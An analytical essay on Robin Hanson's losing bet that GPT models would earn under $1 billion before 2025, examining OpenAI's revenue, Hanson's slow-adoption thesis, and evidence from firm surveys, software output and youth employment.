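Hanson made the bet three months after GPT-3 was released, so it is not a pre-2020 forecast, but it applied a view he already held to a new product. He would win if the GPT line of language models brought in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question that opened on 22 August. Metaculus resolved the question against him.

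The stakes, the odds and the name of the other party do not appear with the question, and searches for them elsewhere found nothing. The odds would help to show how confident Hanson was. Someone who risks an amount a to win an amount b expects to profit if the probability of winning is greater than

a / (a + b).

At even odds, Hanson would have needed to think he had a better than 50% chance of winning. If he had risked $100 to win $900, a chance of just over 10% would have been enough, and losing would be only weak evidence against his judgement.

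Others disagreed about GPT-3's prospects that summer. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Jones called it the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value". The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column that GPT-3 might outperform Google for many searches and so lead to a highly profitable company. He could also imagine whole businesses being built around GPT-3. He reprinted part of the column in *That was then, this is now* (2025).

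Most forecasters were less sure than Hanson. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander described the site's users as "pretty split" on whether GPT would earn the money in time, and thought $1 billion was a reasonable threshold for 50-50 odds. The outcome therefore favours the typical forecaster over Hanson, but only modestly. If Hanson had put his chance of winning at 80%, to use an invented figure, the typical forecaster would have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability he did (0.5/0.2). By January 2025, the 360 people who had forecast on Metaculus gave him a 0.1% chance of winning.

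### OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024

News reports give OpenAI's revenue in two easily confused ways. Annual revenue is what the company earned in a full year. A run rate is what it would earn in a year at its current pace, usually calculated as its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company can therefore have a run rate of $1 billion after earning about $83 million in a single month.

The first two figures in the table below come from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted in the Manifold prediction-market question *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?* The June 2024 figure comes from another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* The total for 2024 comes from Sherwood News, which cites Bloomberg. The two figures for recurring revenue, which is similar to a run rate but excludes one-time deals, come from a news report quoted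 by the programmer Simon Willison.

| Period | Kind of figure | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Run rate | $1 billion |
| February 2024 | Run rate | $2 billion |
| June 2024 | Run rate | $3.4 billion |
| 2024 | Annual revenue | $3.7 billion |
| 2024 | Annual recurring revenue | About $5.5 billion |
| June 2025 | Annual recurring revenue | $10 billion |

The two figures for 2024 show how much the choice between run rate and annual revenue matters when a company is growing quickly. A run rate reflects the most recent months, while annual revenue also includes the weaker months before them.

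OpenAI probably earned slightly less than $1 billion in 2023. Its run rate doubled between August 2023 and February 2024. If revenue had grown at that pace throughout 2023, the year's total would have been about $0.9 billion. If growth was faster before August, the total would be lower because the early months would have contributed less.

Hanson lost his bet that GPT would earn less than $1 billion before 2025. OpenAI earned $3.7 billion in 2024 alone, so he lost whether the bet counted one year's revenue or all revenue since 2020. OpenAI also sells products outside the GPT line, such as image generation, but they would have had to bring in about 73% of its 2024 revenue for him to win, and ChatGPT was its main product.

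Jones was right that GPT-3 had great commercial value but wrong that that value was immediate. OpenAI took three years to reach a revenue run rate of $1 billion, and needed better models and a popular chatbot. For the first two of those years, Hanson's side of the bet probably looked quite good.

High revenue also didn't make OpenAI profitable. It lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI estimates it took in $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, or more than the bet's threshold every month. But running the models for paying and free users cost about $4 billion in the same period, and staff cost another $1 billion, before other expenses such as research. The bet concerned revenue, so these losses and expenses don't help Hanson, but some of the rapid growth may have come from selling AI for less than it cost to provide. OpenAI's chief executive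 has said the company was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscription, because people used it more than he expected.

### Why Hanson still expected a slow change

Hanson restated his forecast in 2025, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. He used "GPT" as economists do, for a general-purpose technology, one that is useful throughout the economy, such as steam power or electricity. In the names of OpenAI's models, the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". Hanson argued that getting most of the value from a general-purpose technology takes decades, because businesses have to reorganize their work and build other equipment to go with it. He expected AI to follow the same pattern.

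He also compared the AI boom to earlier ones, counting four times since 1900 that enthusiasm for automation has risen and fallen roughly together with the American stock market. The first three stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the latest to end "soon". He had been an AI researcher during the 1980s boom and had believed the hype. One of his readers pointed out that OpenAI was then worth $300 billion, too little for investors to be expecting an industrial revolution within ten years. By September 2026, Reuters was reporting that OpenAI hoped to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. His forecast of a crash is unresolved, and he gave no date for it beyond "soon".

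Hanson granted in the same post that millions of people were paying roughly $10 a month for language models. Ten million customers at that price would reach the bet's threshold in ten months. He was asking about much larger effects, such as a noticeable effect on economic growth or on the share of people in work. He had already looked for changes in jobs across the whole economy in his study with Scholl, before GPT-3, so he did not adopt this standard because he lost the bet.

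The bet was a poor test of the original forecast. A billion dollars is about 0.003% of American economic output in 2024, which was about $29 trillion. Someone could have believed that AI would take 50 years to change the economy and still have bet against Hanson. He misjudged how soon people would pay for language models, perhaps because he thought of GPT-3 as one more modest product.

Andrew McAfee, a researcher on technology and business whom Hanson quotes, expected generative AI to take effect faster than steam or electricity because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. He was right about the first stage, adoption. Hanson replied that businesses need much more than easy access to gain from AI, and that many had found it hard to do so. Another of Hanson's readers suggested that AI might eventually do some of the reorganizing itself. This is probably the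 best reason to doubt the historical comparison, since steam engines could not redesign factories. The reader thought this was a long way off. The timing depends on how well AI agents learn to do long, loosely defined jobs.

### How revenue can race ahead of the economy

AI companies' revenue can multiply for years without changing national statistics, because it started so small. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about 0.013% of American output. By August 2026 its run rate was over $40 billion, according to The Business Times, and Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion. Together these equal about a third of 1% of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. The difference between 2% and 2.3% annual growth is hard to see in a single year's figures.

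If the two companies' combined revenue doubled every year, it would exceed 5% of today's American output within four years. Hanson's forecast implies that either revenue growth will slow well before then or customers will be paying for something that adds little to output.

Even a large gain for AI's users may do little for the whole economy if other kinds of work don't improve. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an AI that speeds up writing but not construction. Suppose half of all workers write and half build, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. If writing becomes 100 times as fast, workers can move from writing to building, and by Amdahl's law total output rises by a factor of only

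1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.

Construction becomes relatively expensive and absorbs most of the workers. The Gradient describes a similar pattern over the past few decades, when manufacturing and farming became much more productive and their products became relatively cheap. The effect is weaker if people will buy what AI makes cheap in place of what it doesn't, or if AI also improves construction.

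### Firms, software and jobs

In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened its regular survey question on whether businesses use AI, from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. More firms can answer yes to the new question, so comparing results from before and after the change would overstate the growth in adoption. On the new question alone, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031.

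This is fairly quick for a general-purpose technology, but the survey defines use broadly. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as a user, even if it has not reorganized any of its work. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employers use it is probably higher than the share of firms that use it.

Evidence from software development fits Hanson's argument better. Programmers took up AI early, and their work is unusually easy to measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Finished software also needs design, testing and customers, and AI may not have helped with these as much as with coding.

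Download counts may understate the benefit, however. A program that a company writes for its own staff has value even if nobody outside downloads it, and AI makes such programs cheaper. People also have limited time to try new software, so better products may mostly replace older ones. The study covers only an early stage, and releases could catch up as companies change how they work. Hanson also expects this kind of catch-up, but over decades.

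The employment data are more mixed. In an August 2026 update to their research on young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The overall result fits Hanson's forecast, though the gap for young workers fits less well with his study with Scholl, which found that more automated jobs had not lost workers. The gap could be an early sign that AI affects jobs differently from older automation. It could also partly reflect other changes in the same occupations, such as technology companies hiring less after a period of rapid growth.

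Hanson's other test is economic growth. He did not mention that a boom in data centers can raise growth before AI makes anyone else more productive, because output includes spending on new buildings and equipment. Output per hour worked outside the AI industry would test his claim better, though a rise of a few tenths of a percentage point could still have many causes.

Hanson's forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy has held so far, but fewer than four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared. These figures would also not be very surprising to someone who expected a large change by 2035. They are mostly evidence against forecasts that language models would transform the economy almost at once.
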